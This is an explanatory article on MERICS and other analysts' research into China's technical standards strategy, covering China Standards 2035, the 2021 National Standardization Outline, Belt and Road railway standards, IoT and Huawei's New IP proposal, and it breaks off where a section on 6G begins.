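# MERICS on China's technical standards strategy and China Standards 2035

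## China's standards system and its plans to 2035

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is a think tank in Berlin that studies contemporary China from a European point of view. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set it up in 2013 and remains its main funder. China sanctioned MERICS in March 2021 in response to EU sanctions over abuses in Xinjiang. MERICS has no single programme on technical standards but covers them in many of its reports and comments on industrial policy and technology. Its technology analysts include Rebecca Arcesati, Wendy Chang, Altynay Junusova and Antonia Hmaidi. Arcesati, Chang and Junusova wrote the MERICS report *Embodied AI* (2026) on Chinese robotics. Hmaidi warned in a 2024 comment that US-China rivalry could lead to sub-par standards for quantum technology.

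### What a technical standard does

A technical standard is an agreed written specification for a product, process or system. Companies follow it by choice unless a law or contract requires it. The World Bank's *以标准引领发展* (2025), the Chinese summary of its World Development Report on standards, opens with the example of a plug that fits its socket. People take the fit for granted, but it works because every maker of lamps and kettles builds to an agreed number of pins, pin spacing and voltage.

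Settling the numbers can be worth a lot of money. Suppose the agreed socket includes a safety shutter on which one company holds the patent. Competitors cannot build a compliant socket without that invention, so each owes the company a royalty. Lawyers call such a patent "standard-essential". If the standard is modelled on a firm's existing product, that firm has nothing to change, while its rivals must redesign, retool and test again. Once millions of homes have the socket, even a better plug will be hard to sell if it does not fit.

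Regulators can create a further advantage by tying a standard to the right to sell a product. The EU does this through harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows one is presumed to conform to EU law. Manufacturers can prove compliance in other ways, but these are usually slower and more expensive.

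China has mostly paid licence fees rather than collected them. KAN's *China*, a study by the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, ranks the country as the world's second-largest payer of these fees, because foreign companies created most of the proprietary standards in technology. MERICS's analysts found a financial motive behind Beijing's standards strategy. Their policy digest from late 2021, *Carbon neutrality plan + Standard setting + Tech upgrades in IoT industry*, predicted that Chinese firms would gain royalties and avoid the cost of adapting to rival standards.

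### Who writes the standards

Three formal bodies write international standards. ISO covers most fields, IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and the ITU, a United Nations agency, covers telecommunications. National standards organisations take part in ISO and IEC, while the ITU's members are states. Industry groups also do a great deal of this work, such as 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G and 6G. The EU recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the makers of European standards.

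In Europe and the United States, industry does most of the drafting of standards. *The Shape of Things to Come* (Rühlig 2021), a report for the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, describes the prevailing international model as private, voluntary and self-regulatory. Governments also have a role. The European Commission steers a good part of European work through its requests, and Rühlig calls the European model a public-private partnership.

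The state is at the center of China's standards system, which Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, described in 2025. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), coordinates strategy, approves projects and represents China in ISO and IEC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) represents China in the ITU. Technical committees of public and private experts draft national and sector standards and report to the ministry in charge of their field. Ministries run research institutes that do much of the technical work. Central and regional governments reportedly pay companies that lead the development of standards.

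This system began with translations of Soviet standards, as *Standardization in China* recounts, and for decades government bodies controlled all of it. Reforms that started in 2014 loosened that control. According to *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis (Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson, 2021), the reforms let organisations outside government issue association standards, which resemble the voluntary, industry-driven standards of Europe and the United States. A revised Standardization Law, passed in 2017 and effective from 2018, gave association standards legal status and abolished mandatory sector and local standards, so only national standards can now bind companies directly.

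Five tiers remain. SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026) sets out their size with figures from Li Aixian, a former vice president of the China National Institute of Standardization. (SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, is a project that the European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and the three European standards bodies fund jointly.)

| Tier | Who writes the standards | Number in early 2026 |
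|---|---|---|
| National | Technical committees under SAC and the ministries | Over 50,000, including over 2,500 mandatory ones |
| Sector and local (two tiers) | Ministries; provincial and city authorities | Over 150,000 |
| Association | Industry associations and federations | Over 122,000, from 8,415 organisations |
| Enterprise | Individual companies | No figure |

Association standards outnumber national ones by more than two to one. That is a large change in a decade, but it overstates the associations' independence, because SESEC finds that government dominates some of their standards too. Clingendael describes the result as orchestration, in which officials coordinate and companies supply the expertise. It says the reform strengthened the state-centred system by bringing in knowledge that ministries lacked.

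### From China Standards 2035 to the Outline

China Standards 2035 was a research project, begun in 2018 under SAC's leadership, to prepare a long-term strategy. The strategy itself is the National Standardization Development Outline, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 10 October 2021. The Diplomat's *What's Behind China's New National Standardization Outline Document* (2022) called it the first official document to detail China's ambitions in the field for the coming decade. Western writing on the subject uses the name "China Standards 2035" most often, and often misapplies it. For example, *In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, from the Brussels trade-policy think tank ECIPE, says China announced a strategy of that name in 2020.

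The distinction matters because Beijing did not adopt everything the project's researchers recommended. Sheehan and colleagues report that the recommendations met fierce resistance inside the bureaucracy, above all from ministries and local standardization bureaus that feared losing their power to set standards.

The full English text in SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021) contains four numerical targets for 2025:

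- More than 50 percent of state research projects on common key technologies and applied science should produce standards research.
- The average time to develop a national standard should fall below 18 months. (MERICS gives the earlier figure as 24 months.)
- The conversion rate of international standards into domestic ones should exceed 85 percent.
- China should have more than 50 national "technical standard innovation bases".

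The first of these is awkwardly worded even in Chinese. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead translates it as the proportion of standardization research within such projects. Either way, it is a looser test than a count of published standards.

The goal for 2035 includes no numerical targets. It calls for a system that is "market-driven, government-led, enterprise-oriented" and internationally compatible, but still has "Chinese characteristics". The officials who carry out the policy are left to work out how the market can drive the system while the government leads it. Two closing provisions, both in the same item, suggest that the emphasis is on government leadership. They affirm the Party's overall leadership over standardization and require provinces to include standardization in their assessments of government performance.

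The Outline commits China to meeting its obligations as a member of international standards bodies and taking an active part in them. It calls for cooperation on standards with countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and for dialogue with the BRICS and APEC groups. Officials are to translate more Chinese standards, seek mutual recognition with other countries, and encourage professional international standards organisations to settle in China. The Outline also promises foreign-invested companies that they can take part in Chinese standard-setting "according to law".

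MERICS doubted that this promise adds much. It wrote that foreign companies already formally had equal rights but in practice faced barriers to information and voting rights. Rühlig's survey and interviews with members of the European Chamber support this. A significant share of European firms took part, particularly in construction, petrochemicals and information technology, but he also lists nine kinds of obstacle, including informal limits on foreign votes, restricted access to leadership posts in technical committees, and high participation fees.

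According to Rühlig, the Outline omits two ideas from the China Standards 2035 project: a plan to streamline the domestic system, and a "BRI Regional Standards Forum", a new international standards organisation that China would have dominated. The forum might have split international standardisation into rival camps. Rühlig cautions that officials may continue to discuss both ideas, and the plan to streamline the domestic system has since come back.

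### Three readings of the strategy

MERICS read the Outline chiefly as industrial policy. Its analysts argued that Beijing wants scientific breakthroughs to turn quickly into commercial gains and standards, and would rather not leave this to chance or the market. They also noted that China still had far to go, since only 1.8 percent of international standards were Chinese, even though it led in areas like 5G. They expected multinational companies in biotechnology, AI, high-speed rail, new energy vehicles and robotics to face more Chinese research funding, stiffer competition and more Chinese proposals for standards.

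Sheehan and colleagues saw a slight shift towards industry and thought it credible because no government employs enough engineers to write all the standards a modern economy needs. They were more worried about China's purpose in setting standards. Elsewhere, standards mainly help products work together, but Chinese officials also use them to push manufacturers to upgrade, by setting requirements above what many factories can currently meet. This may work in a mature industry, but in a fast-moving one an early standard can lock companies into a technology that soon falls behind, whereas competing standards would have let them change course.

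Rühlig stressed continuity more. He argued that the reforms had taken China from a state-controlled system to a state-centric one, and that this approach would persist for the foreseeable future even if the market gained a larger role. His view is close to that of the Carnegie analysts, who thought that a bigger role for companies would bolster the state's system. They differ mostly in how much they expected a larger market role to achieve.

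The 85 percent target divided opinion more sharply. MERICS noted that China had long used its own national standards as a trade barrier, which the size of its market made possible. But Chinese firms were now looking to sell worldwide, and separate standards at home would hurt them abroad. MERICS therefore took the target as a sign that Beijing wanted to avoid decoupling. Sheehan and colleagues expected other governments to be more suspicious, because China can align domestic and international standards either by adopting standards others have written or by persuading international bodies to adopt its own.

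They also advised against putting much weight on the 85 percent figure, with good reason. Both they and MERICS described it as the share of *Chinese* standards that match international ones, but the Outline's wording refers to the share of *international* standards that China has converted. These can differ widely. If there were 100 international standards and 300 Chinese ones, and China adopted 85 of the 100, its conversion rate would be 85 percent, but only 28 percent of Chinese standards would have an international counterpart. MERICS noted that Beijing had not explained the calculation, and gave earlier rates of 35 percent for 2010 and 24 percent for 2019. Those look like shares of Chinese standards. If so, the target was a good deal less ambitious than the jump from 24 to 85 suggests.

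### What happened by 2025

China passed the conversion target. China Daily's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026) cites a SAMR briefing that put the rate at 88.9 percent at the end of 2025. Li Aixian's figures, which SESEC presented less than three months later, put it above 94 percent. Neither source explains the difference, which lends some support to the Carnegie analysts' warning.

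According to the same briefing, China converted 1,510 international standards into domestic ones during 2025 and led the writing of 285 new ISO and IEC standards. The second number rose 26.7 percent in a year, but for now alignment probably still consists mostly of adopting standards that others wrote. This fits MERICS's reading better than the more suspicious one. It is hard to tell from these figures whether foreign companies find the Chinese versions usable, because a country can adopt a standard with modifications. Rühlig had urged Beijing to adopt more international standards word for word.

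The best available judgement on the remaining targets comes from the SESEC project, which concluded in April 2026 that China had met most of its goals for 2025 because officials had performance indicators to satisfy, and had missed some because of difficulties within government or unrealistic targets. It did not specify which. SESEC found progress in financing, in links between standards and regulation, and in standards for carbon emissions and emerging technologies, but little in company-led standard-setting or in coordination between the tiers.

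Performance indicators have a drawback, which shows in the volume of output. One of the Outline's aims was to move from quantity to quality. Yet Xinhua's *China's issuance of national standards up 56 pct in 2025* (2026) reported that China issued 4,929 national standards in 2025, 56 percent more than the year before. SESEC's *SAMR*, a note on another official briefing, gives 13,000 new or revised national standards for the whole five-year period. If the two counts are comparable, China issued well over a third of the standards in the final year, which looks much like a rush to meet a deadline. Sheehan and colleagues had predicted such a burst of activity, as officials and companies looked for ways to show they were contributing.

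For a former senior official, Li is frank about the system's problems. A national standard and a separate sectoral one both regulate the fuel consumption of commercial trucks. More than 400 association standards deal with drones, and many associations put speed and quantity ahead of rigour. Some local standards for connected vehicles set local conditions for market access, which undercuts the national market that standards are supposed to unify. In a survey of 1,533 listed "Little Giants", smaller companies that lead in specialised niches, over half had never helped set a national standard.

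This evidence does not fit well with the fear of premature standardization. Li complains that standards lag behind new products, so that owners of smart-home devices often need a separate app for nearly every one. Lock-in may still become a problem in particular technologies, but the problems Chinese specialists themselves describe are duplication and delay. Rühlig's forecast about the role of the state has held up well, as SESEC still calls the system strongly government-controlled. The Outline also called for a scheme to recognise "standard-based innovative enterprises", but in 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) reported that SAMR had stopped evaluating and accrediting them.

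### The next five years

Streamlining, which the Outline had left out, returned to the agenda in 2025. Premier Li Qiang led a State Council study session on standards that October, and SESEC dates a new round of reform to the same year. The proposals Li Aixian set out would drastically cut the number of provincial and city standards and turn good association standards in emerging fields into national ones. The bureaucratic obstacle remains. Seventeen other bodies, from the central bank to the ministry of public security, co-signed SAMR's last action plan for the Outline, *贯彻实施《国家标准化发展纲要》行动计划（2024—2025年）* (2024), and many of them have their own standards to defend.

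Officials are also making more standards compulsory. In *国新办举行新闻发布会 介绍市场监管服务经济高质量发展情况* (2026), the State Council Information Office's transcript of the February briefing, SAMR official Liu Hongsheng said that standards on health, safety and the environment should be mandatory wherever possible, and promised to make important voluntary standards mandatory too. This makes it more important for foreign companies to take part in drafting. Liu also announced pilot schemes, linked to the Hainan free-trade port and other free-trade zones, that would invite international experts to help build China's standards system.

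The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Xinhua published in March 2026, covers the years to 2030. SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up* cites a Chinese institute's count of 48 provisions on standards in the plan. They call for standards in 6G, computing infrastructure, data trading and product carbon footprints. The Party's proposal for the plan, summarised in SESEC's *12 Items Related to Standards in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, also asks for greater compatibility between military and civilian standards, which European companies with Chinese partners may want to watch.

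On trade, the plan seeks greater compatibility between domestic and international standards but also encourages the use of Chinese standards abroad. SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China's International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan* reports that eight international railway projects have already adopted Chinese standards, including the high-speed line from Jakarta to Bandung.

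## Chinese standards in trade, infrastructure and connected devices

Chinese standards can spread abroad through construction projects such as the Jakarta–Bandung railway, without a vote in ISO or IEC. Since 2016, MERICS has studied how China uses standards outside these formal bodies. Its early work dealt with China's own market, where a national standard can keep foreign products out. Later studies examined Chinese standards in trade policy, infrastructure and connected devices.

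### National standards as industrial policy

Made in China 2025 is the State Council's 2015 industrial plan to upgrade Chinese manufacturing and reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Wübbeke, Meissner and colleagues (2016), in *Made in China 2025*, judged China generally willing to harmonise its standards with international ones. For example, China's reference architecture for smart manufacturing (a template for how machines, software and networks fit together) closely resembled Germany's. They expected more Chinese competition in international standard-setting, but noted that this competition took place within established organisations.

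MERICS was concerned about strategic industries, where China sometimes wrote national standards that deliberately differed from international ones. In the worst case, a foreign manufacturer would have to leave the market or build to the Chinese specification and pay royalties on the patents in it. The examples were WAPI for wireless networks, charging stations for electric vehicles, and 4G. The 4G example is questionable. MERICS called the Chinese standard FDD-LTE, but China promoted the TD-LTE variant, which 3GPP had accepted as part of the international standard.

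Wübbeke and colleagues worried most about cloud computing, industrial software and big data. Chinese standards matched international ones less often in these fields than in basic standards such as those for safety. They advised foreign companies and industry associations to take part in Chinese standardisation while they still could.

In 2020 there was still room to influence China's standards for the "industrial internet", the digital platforms that connect factory machines. *Chinas digitale Plattformökonomie* (Arcesati, Holzmann et al., 2020) reported that Chinese authorities had published 13.9 percent of the 324 standards they had planned and were working on another 23.1 percent. The remaining 63 percent were still to come. The gaps hurt Chinese companies too, since manufacturers in a 2016 Deloitte survey named missing interoperability standards as a main obstacle. The study's English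 summary, MERICS's *China's digital platform economy*, therefore recommends that foreign companies take part in setting the standards.

That recommendation was hard to follow. TC260, China's national committee for information security standards, had admitted foreign companies since 2016. But foreign industry representatives said they could attend only if they did not hold up the agenda, and the committee moved some of its standards work to a group with no foreign members. Chinese companies had much better access. Haier, the appliance maker, led ISO's first project on mass customisation (tailoring factory goods to individual buyers) and a domestic working group set up under China Standards 2035. Arcesati and colleagues, writing before the Outline appeared, called China Standards 2035 a strategy.

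However, they saw cybersecurity and data rules, rather than standards, as the main hurdle for foreign companies, though the two overlap. China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme grades information systems by the harm a failure could cause, and factory platforms would probably fall into a grade that requires audits and certification. A foreign supplier could therefore have to meet security standards that it had little say in writing.

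### Stalling, competing and circumventing

The MERICS study *China's Rule and Standard-Setting Ambitions for Global Trade* (Ferchen, des Garets Geddes and Pongratz, 2021) usually uses "standard" to mean a trade rule, such as a clause on labour rights or public procurement, rather than a technical standard. The German economics ministry commissioned the study, which was completed in July 2020 and published a year later with three updated charts. It sorts China's methods into three approaches.

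| Approach | Where China uses it | Main rules at issue | Technical standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | World Trade Organization (WTO) | Procurement, subsidies, intellectual property, market access | Little or nothing |
| Competing | Free trade agreements | Environment, labour, competition, intellectual property, e-commerce | Little or nothing |
| Circumventing | Infrastructure loans, special economic zones, digital projects and commercial courts, mainly in emerging markets | Customs, tax, environmental review, dispute settlement | Railway, construction and digital standards |

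Critics who accuse China of stalling say it uses its WTO membership as cover for its industrial policy. When China joined in 2001, its leaders wanted outside commitments to help push through reforms at home. Ferchen and colleagues argue that Beijing has since grown comfortable with the existing rules and resists tighter ones. It has kept its industrial subsidies and delayed joining the Agreement on Government Procurement, which opens public contracts to foreign bidders.

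China competes through its own trade agreements. It had none before 2001, but by the time of the study it had signed 17 and was negotiating ten more. Although China has promised "high-standard" agreements since 2015, MERICS found its agreements weaker than the EU's. Their environmental commitments were inconsistent, and their labour clauses were rare and hard to enforce. In its 2013 agreement with Switzerland, China pledged to uphold its commitments to the International Labour Organization, yet it had ratified only four of the organization's eight fundamental conventions. Undemanding agreements can still attract partners, and Ferchen and colleagues warned that China could adapt to its partners' preferences and fill gaps where the EU had no agreement.

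Chinese technical standards can spread abroad through infrastructure lending. In a typical package, a Chinese state bank lends most of the money for a railway or dam on condition that Chinese state-owned companies build it. Some borrowers guarantee repayment with long-term exports of oil or other commodities. The contractor builds to the specifications it knows, which gives the host country a reason to keep buying compatible Chinese equipment and services.

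The study's main example is the railway from the Kenyan port of Mombasa, planned to run on to Uganda, Rwanda, Burundi and South Sudan. Chinese authorities hailed it as a success in bringing Chinese railway standards to Africa. MERICS drew here on a 2014 Brookings article. *Picking up steam* explained that Africa's mix of track gauges made a regional network difficult, and that Chinese companies persuaded governments that accepting Chinese standards would solve the problem. The railway was then years from completion, so the article is good evidence of what China wanted but gives little indication of what would last.

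Ferchen and colleagues say the deal for the Kamchay hydroelectric dam in Cambodia allowed Chinese environmental impact assessments to replace local government reviews, but they give no source. This case is about regulation, since it concerns who judges a project's effects. SOAS China Institute's *A Tale of Two BRI Railroad Megaprojects in East Africa* (2021) takes nearly the opposite view of Chinese companies in Africa, arguing that Beijing's policy of non-interference makes them adapt to whatever regulations and standards suit the host country. Both accounts can be true if the result depends on what the host government insists on.

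The study's other examples have less to do with technical standards. Special economic zones mostly offer ways around customs and tax rules, and the China International Commercial Court, created in 2018, settles disputes. Ferchen and colleagues also expected China to embed its "technology and cyber standards" abroad through surveillance and e-commerce systems, but they did not name a specification that had spread this way. Their advice to the EU is accordingly about trade. They recommend that it compete harder in emerging markets, revive its neglected strategy for connecting Europe and Asia, and offer China cooperation on WTO reform only as part of a wider competitive strategy.

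### Standards for connected devices

*The Connection of Everything* (Lee 2021) examines China's role in setting standards for the Internet of Things, the growing collection of cars, appliances and machines that exchange data online. ISO and IEC had adopted 18 standards in this field by late 2020, ten of them proposed by Chinese organisations. The Wuxi IoT Research Institute led work on the most important, ISO/IEC 30141, which sets out a common architecture for such systems. The institute's director compared the standard to a constitutional law, and the European Commission has committed to promoting it. These are signs of Chinese influence, but other countries' representatives also had to approve the standards, so the number of proposals overstates how Chinese the results are.

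Domestic standard-setting was less orderly. MIIT and SAC both oversaw standards for connected devices, and in 2019 SAC set up a national committee to coordinate them. The committee did not include the association that writes communication standards for MIIT, so some of the work remained separate. In January 2021 SAC's website listed 76 national, 30 industrial and 62 local standards for the Internet of Things, and Lee thought some of them probably overlapped. He also cited an estimate that only 15 percent of TC260's standards were aligned with international ones. This suggests that the divergence Wübbeke and colleagues had seen in security-sensitive fields persisted.

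Chinese companies also influence the field by building and selling on a scale few others can match. Huawei, China Telecom and China Unicom were leading developers of narrowband IoT, a mobile technology for simple devices like meters and sensors. By one estimate, China had around 90 percent of the world's narrowband connections in December 2019. That share reflects China's scale, but also how little the rest of the world had adopted the technology. The Japanese operator NTT closed its service in 2020, apparently for lack of customers.

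Xiaomi claimed that its platform connected 325 million smart-home appliances by the end of 2020. European companies had also linked some of their services to Chinese platforms. Siemens offered its industrial operating system in China through Alibaba's cloud, and Bosch used Huawei's cloud.

Lee's main recommendation was that Europe should not count on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies worldwide to follow EU rules because they want to sell in the EU. He argued that specifying standards achieves little unless European companies also make competitive products. He also argued that European diplomats would have to pay more attention to developing countries, since many of them did not share Europe's worries about Chinese suppliers. South Africa and Kenya, for example, had chosen Huawei for their 5G networks.

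He was more open to cooperation than Ferchen and colleagues. He proposed working with China to protect the "public core" of the internet, meaning shared systems such as domain names and network protocols, even if this meant doing less to promote European political values. Europe would still need to guard against the security risks of connecting to Chinese networks, and might have to limit some connections. But he thought it should not overreact when Chinese companies took part in writing standards.

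### Do Chinese standards stay in place?

In 2019, before most of these studies appeared, the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (UI) listed foreign infrastructure investment as one of three foundations of China's power over standards. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* argues that China's bilateral agreements on standards create long-term dependencies, especially in countries that lack the capacity to write their own standards. Those countries may then support Chinese proposals in international bodies.

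China has signed many agreements with foreign partners to cooperate on standards or recognise each other's. Clingendael counts 90 with 52 countries and regions by September 2019, and Ifri's *Technical Standards, Soft Connectivity and China's Belt and Road*, from February 2025, gives 108 with 65 partners. These agreements do not show that a country has adopted Chinese standards or kept using them. John Seaman, who wrote the Ifri paper, calls the Belt and Road's work on standards a patchwork. He expects Chinese standards to spread mainly through actual investments, and notes that Chinese companies also want their standards to be compatible with those of foreign partners and competitors.

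Beijing's ambitions are still growing. In the China Daily article *BRI moves from concrete and cargo to standard setting*, Cai and Gan (2026) describe a shift in emphasis from building railways and ports to agreeing on rules.

Changing a railway's track width, electrification or signalling is very costly, according to a warning from the International Union of Railways cited in Earley (2021), *Chinese Infrastructure Provision to the Global South*, a briefing for the South African Institute of International Affairs. A line built to Chinese standards will therefore probably keep them for a long time. The same costs also discourage countries from converting existing railways to Chinese standards. Laos, which had almost no railway, built its 414-kilometre line to China to Chinese standards, while Cambodia proposed to keep using its existing metre-gauge track. Earley concludes that construction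 costs and border procedures are bigger problems than standards, and notes that Malaysia's quarrel with its Chinese contractor was about price.

A country that buys network equipment from Huawei can become dependent on the company without adopting a Chinese standard. Lee cites an estimate, which he calls controversial, that Huawei has equipped 70 percent of Africa's wireless broadband networks. Replacing that equipment would be expensive. But mobile networks generally follow 3GPP specifications, which Huawei's European competitors also use.

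The best test so far of whether Chinese standards lock countries in is MERICS's own example, the railway from Mombasa. Brookings' *China and the East Africa railways* noted in 2017 that this line and the one from Addis Ababa to Djibouti both used Chinese standards, and mentioned the convenience of connecting future lines to them. China later refused further lending and the Mombasa line stopped at Naivasha, well short of the Ugandan border, as The Standard's *Ruto, Museveni meet for rail link* (2026) recounts. *Uganda unplugs from China railway project* (Sandner, Lubega and Ünveren, 2023) reported that Uganda was abandoning its Chinese partners and turning to Turkey. In October 2024 Uganda signed a contract with the Turkish company Yapi Merkezi for a line from the Kenyan border to Kampala, built mainly to European standards rather than the Chinese ones that critics' fears of lock-in would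 predict.

Kenya and Uganda use the same track gauge, but that is not enough for trains to cross the border. Zawya's *Uganda prefers European standard for SGR, throwing off Kenya* explains that Uganda plans an electric railway, which Kenya's diesel locomotives could not use. Uganda has a strong interest in solving the problem because it hopes the railway will cut the cost of moving a container from Mombasa to Kampala from $3,200 to $1,600.

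Ugandan and Kenyan officials met for three days in November 2025 and agreed on steps to make track design, power supply, signalling, communications and rolling stock compatible. According to allAfrica's *Uganda, Kenya Ramp Up SGR Land Acquisition After Harmonising Standards* (2025), their decisions are binding wherever the Ugandan line meets Kenya's, and Yapi Merkezi's contract already requires it to ensure compatibility. Uganda's project coordinator said the two sets of standards could work together once engineers had refined the specifications.

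The Chinese-built line in Kenya has therefore constrained Uganda's railway at the border, but it did not determine who would build that railway or which standards most of it would follow. The line seems to have had more influence within Kenya, where the Chinese contractor that built the stretch to Naivasha will also work on the next one, to Kisumu. The presidents of Kenya and Uganda launched the extension towards the border in March 2026. The compromise cannot be tested in operation until both countries finish their lines.

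## China in international standards bodies: internet protocols, 6G and wireless security

Uganda could choose the standards for most of its railway, but countries have less freedom with the internet or mobile phones, where a standard is of little use unless nearly everyone adopts it. To shape these technologies, China has to win over its competitors in standards bodies where they also have a say.

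### China's share of the work

China has quickly gained leadership positions in international standards bodies. In ISO, it held 21 in 1998 and 373 in 2023, according to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) by the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney. These positions include committee secretariats, which manage the work and help set the agenda, and convenors of working groups, where experts draft the standards. China takes part in more ISO committees than any other country but still runs fewer of them than Germany.

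| Measure | China | Germany | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committees joined, March 2025 | 778 | 721 | 562 | Clingendael |
| ISO secretariats, March 2025 | 90 | 134 | 92 | Clingendael |
| IEC secretariats, 2024 | 15 | 38 | 27 | United States Studies Centre |

In the newest ISO count, published by SESEC (2026), China has 104 secretariats and more than 14,000 experts, and ranks fourth. A count from a year earlier ranked it third with only 90 secretariats, so the two sources probably count committees differently. ANSI's *U.S. Secretariats* gives the American total as more than 100, which puts China roughly level with the United States.

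Rich countries as a group still dominate leadership posts. OECD members held 84 percent of ISO's leadership positions in 2023 and have held over 90 percent of IEC secretariats for a decade. The United States Studies Centre also compared each country's posts with its output of patents and scientific articles, and found that China has fewer posts than expected from its output, while Germany has more. Chinese subsidies may inflate the number of patents, so China's real shortfall could be smaller.

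By ECIPE's count, Chinese companies made up 15 percent of 3GPP's membership in 2022, compared with 28 percent for the EU and 21 percent for the United States. 3GPP tries to decide by consensus but can hold a vote, in which a proposal needs 71 percent to pass. If votes followed those shares, Chinese companies acting together could not pass or block a proposal on their own.

The exception is the ITU, where Chinese companies' share of written contributions to telecommunication standards rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2021. Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study that the US Congress ordered from a defence contractor's subsidiary, found that no country dominates ISO in this way, and attributed part of China's lead in the ITU to openings that nobody else competed for.

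Chinese nationals have also held the top post in all three formal bodies. The most controversial was Zhao Houlin, the ITU's secretary-general from 2015 to 2022, who defended Huawei against American accusations. Critics said he had failed to act as an impartial civil servant. In *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies*, a report for the Dutch research centre LeidenAsiaCentre, Voo and Creemers (2021) thought he could equally have been defending the ITU's own work on 5G, to which Huawei had contributed.

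### Why proposals are a poor measure of influence

China submitted 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, nearly 16 percent more than the year before, according to Li's *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* (2026), a newspaper article based on SAMR figures. The state solicits these proposals. SESEC's *China Launches Call for 2026 ISO Standard Projects* describes an open call that SAMR issued in September 2025, with a deadline five weeks later. Officials also screen bids for posts. In April 2026 they gave preliminary approval to three competing Chinese bids for a single IEC avionics secretariat, according to SESEC's *SAMR Announces Preliminary Approvals for Chinese Institutions Seeking Key IEC Roles* (2026).

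Financial incentives add to the number of Chinese proposals. Exovera found that Chinese authorities pay the highest rewards for work on international standards, and Voo and Creemers report that some payments require only filing an application, whether or not it succeeds. Participants in the ITU complained to the US government that dozens of low-quality proposals were overwhelming their groups. Practitioners made similar complaints to Clingendael about standards bodies in general.

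The totals are unreliable. In November 2025 a Chinese official put the number of proposals over the previous five years at 880, according to SESEC. Two months later SAMR gave a figure of 1,740. Neither source explains the difference.

Adopted standards are a better measure, but they also vary in weight. The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA, 2026) announced that China had led development of the first international standard for industrial 5G. The document is a "publicly available specification", which the IEC can issue with less agreement than a full standard requires.

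According to the MERICS report *Fragmenting Cyberspace* (von Carnap, Hmaidi and colleagues, 2023), Chinese companies held 33 percent of the patents declared essential to 5G, and EU companies held 17.1 percent. But companies decide for themselves which patents to declare. Other inventors cite the European and American patents more often, and MERICS judged those patents more important to 5G overall.

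### New IP and its successors

The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each connected device an address and sets the format in which data travel. A computer sending a photograph splits it into small packets and writes the destination's address on each. Routers read the address and pass the packet along, whether it contains part of a photograph or part of a phone call. A companion protocol, TCP, puts the packets back in order at the other end and has any missing ones sent again. Because the network can deliver packets without identifying their contents, people can invent new services without asking its operators for permission.

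Huawei presented "New IP" at the ITU in 2019. It had worked on it with two state-owned carriers, China Unicom and China Telecom, and a research institute under MIIT. von Carnap and colleagues explain that the network would have handled each kind of traffic according to its application. Control would have shifted to the network operator, who could give a remote-controlled machine priority over a film, but could also filter out particular content or charge a video service for the data it sends.

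The proposal became widely known in March 2020, when the Financial Times reported that it included a "shut-up command" that would allow a central point in the network to block all traffic to and from an address. Huawei replied that the command was a defence against attacks that flood a target with data, and that American engineers were developing similar tools.

Voo and Creemers thought the newspaper had made serious errors. Huawei had asked the ITU to start research on future networks and had not submitted a standard. Huawei's technical paper lacked detail and left many engineering problems unsolved. They also pointed out that China already censors content and shuts down connections under the existing protocol. Beijing therefore did not need New IP for control at home, though it might have made control easier to build into other countries' networks.

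The choice of the ITU as the venue was more revealing, because internet protocols are usually developed in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is open to any engineer and works by "rough consensus and running code". China had little presence in the IETF's leadership. In the ITU's study groups, only governments vote, and Chinese experts held management posts in all but one of the groups on telecommunications. Many developing countries also prefer the ITU because they lack the specialists and money to be heard in industry-run bodies. Voo and Creemers considered it plausible that China was trying to move the work to a friendlier venue, though they admitted they could only speculate about motives.

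The ITU was less receptive to New IP than that suggests. It works by consensus, and concerns about the proposal's compatibility with the existing internet held up the debate until March 2022. Engineers objected that the IETF was already working on the problems Huawei had listed. Clingendael attributes the proposal's failure to both political resistance and a lack of technical detail. Even if the ITU had approved New IP, thousands of companies would have had to rebuild their equipment to adopt it. IPv6, the current version of the Internet Protocol, existed in draft in 1998 but became a full standard only in 2017, and in January 2021 it still carried only a third of visits to Google.

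MERICS's main contribution is to trace what followed New IP. Von Carnap and colleagues found elements of it in other ITU proposals and described two related technologies that build on IPv6 instead of replacing it. Segment routing, or SRv6, lets a network write a packet's route into the packet. IPv6+ is a Chinese package that includes such features and can treat applications differently. In 2019, Huawei, the state carriers and others formed a group to promote IPv6+ under the guidance of China's internet regulator. Within a few years, they reported that more than 100 networks used it. South Africa had also begun to adopt it.

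The MERICS team also noticed a change in how Chinese delegates present their ideas. For instance, the delegates had proposed a "flattened network" as a way to cut carbon emissions. Only a reader familiar with earlier Chinese proposals would recognise this as a reference to IPv6+.

The report probably makes these technologies look more Chinese than they are. It traces all three to an MIIT-sponsored partnership, but engineers at the American company Cisco did much of the early work on segment routing, and the IETF has standardised it. Elsewhere the report acknowledges that Western companies are developing similar ideas for factories and other specialised networks, where they may improve efficiency and security. It also calls IPv6+ experimental and unlikely to become dominant. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, had set up and then closed a working group on it.

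New IP is therefore good evidence that China wants governments to have more control over internet standards, and that it will rephrase an idea and try again. There is much less evidence of any effect on the internet outside China. Internet routing specialists interviewed for Clingendael's 2025 report said they had seen no disruption in traffic to and from China.

### One 6G or two?

Unlike the internet, mobile networks began with competing standards, and the world converged on a single standard only with 4G and 5G. In *Fragmenting technology* (2023), Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of MERICS warned that 6G might reverse this convergence.

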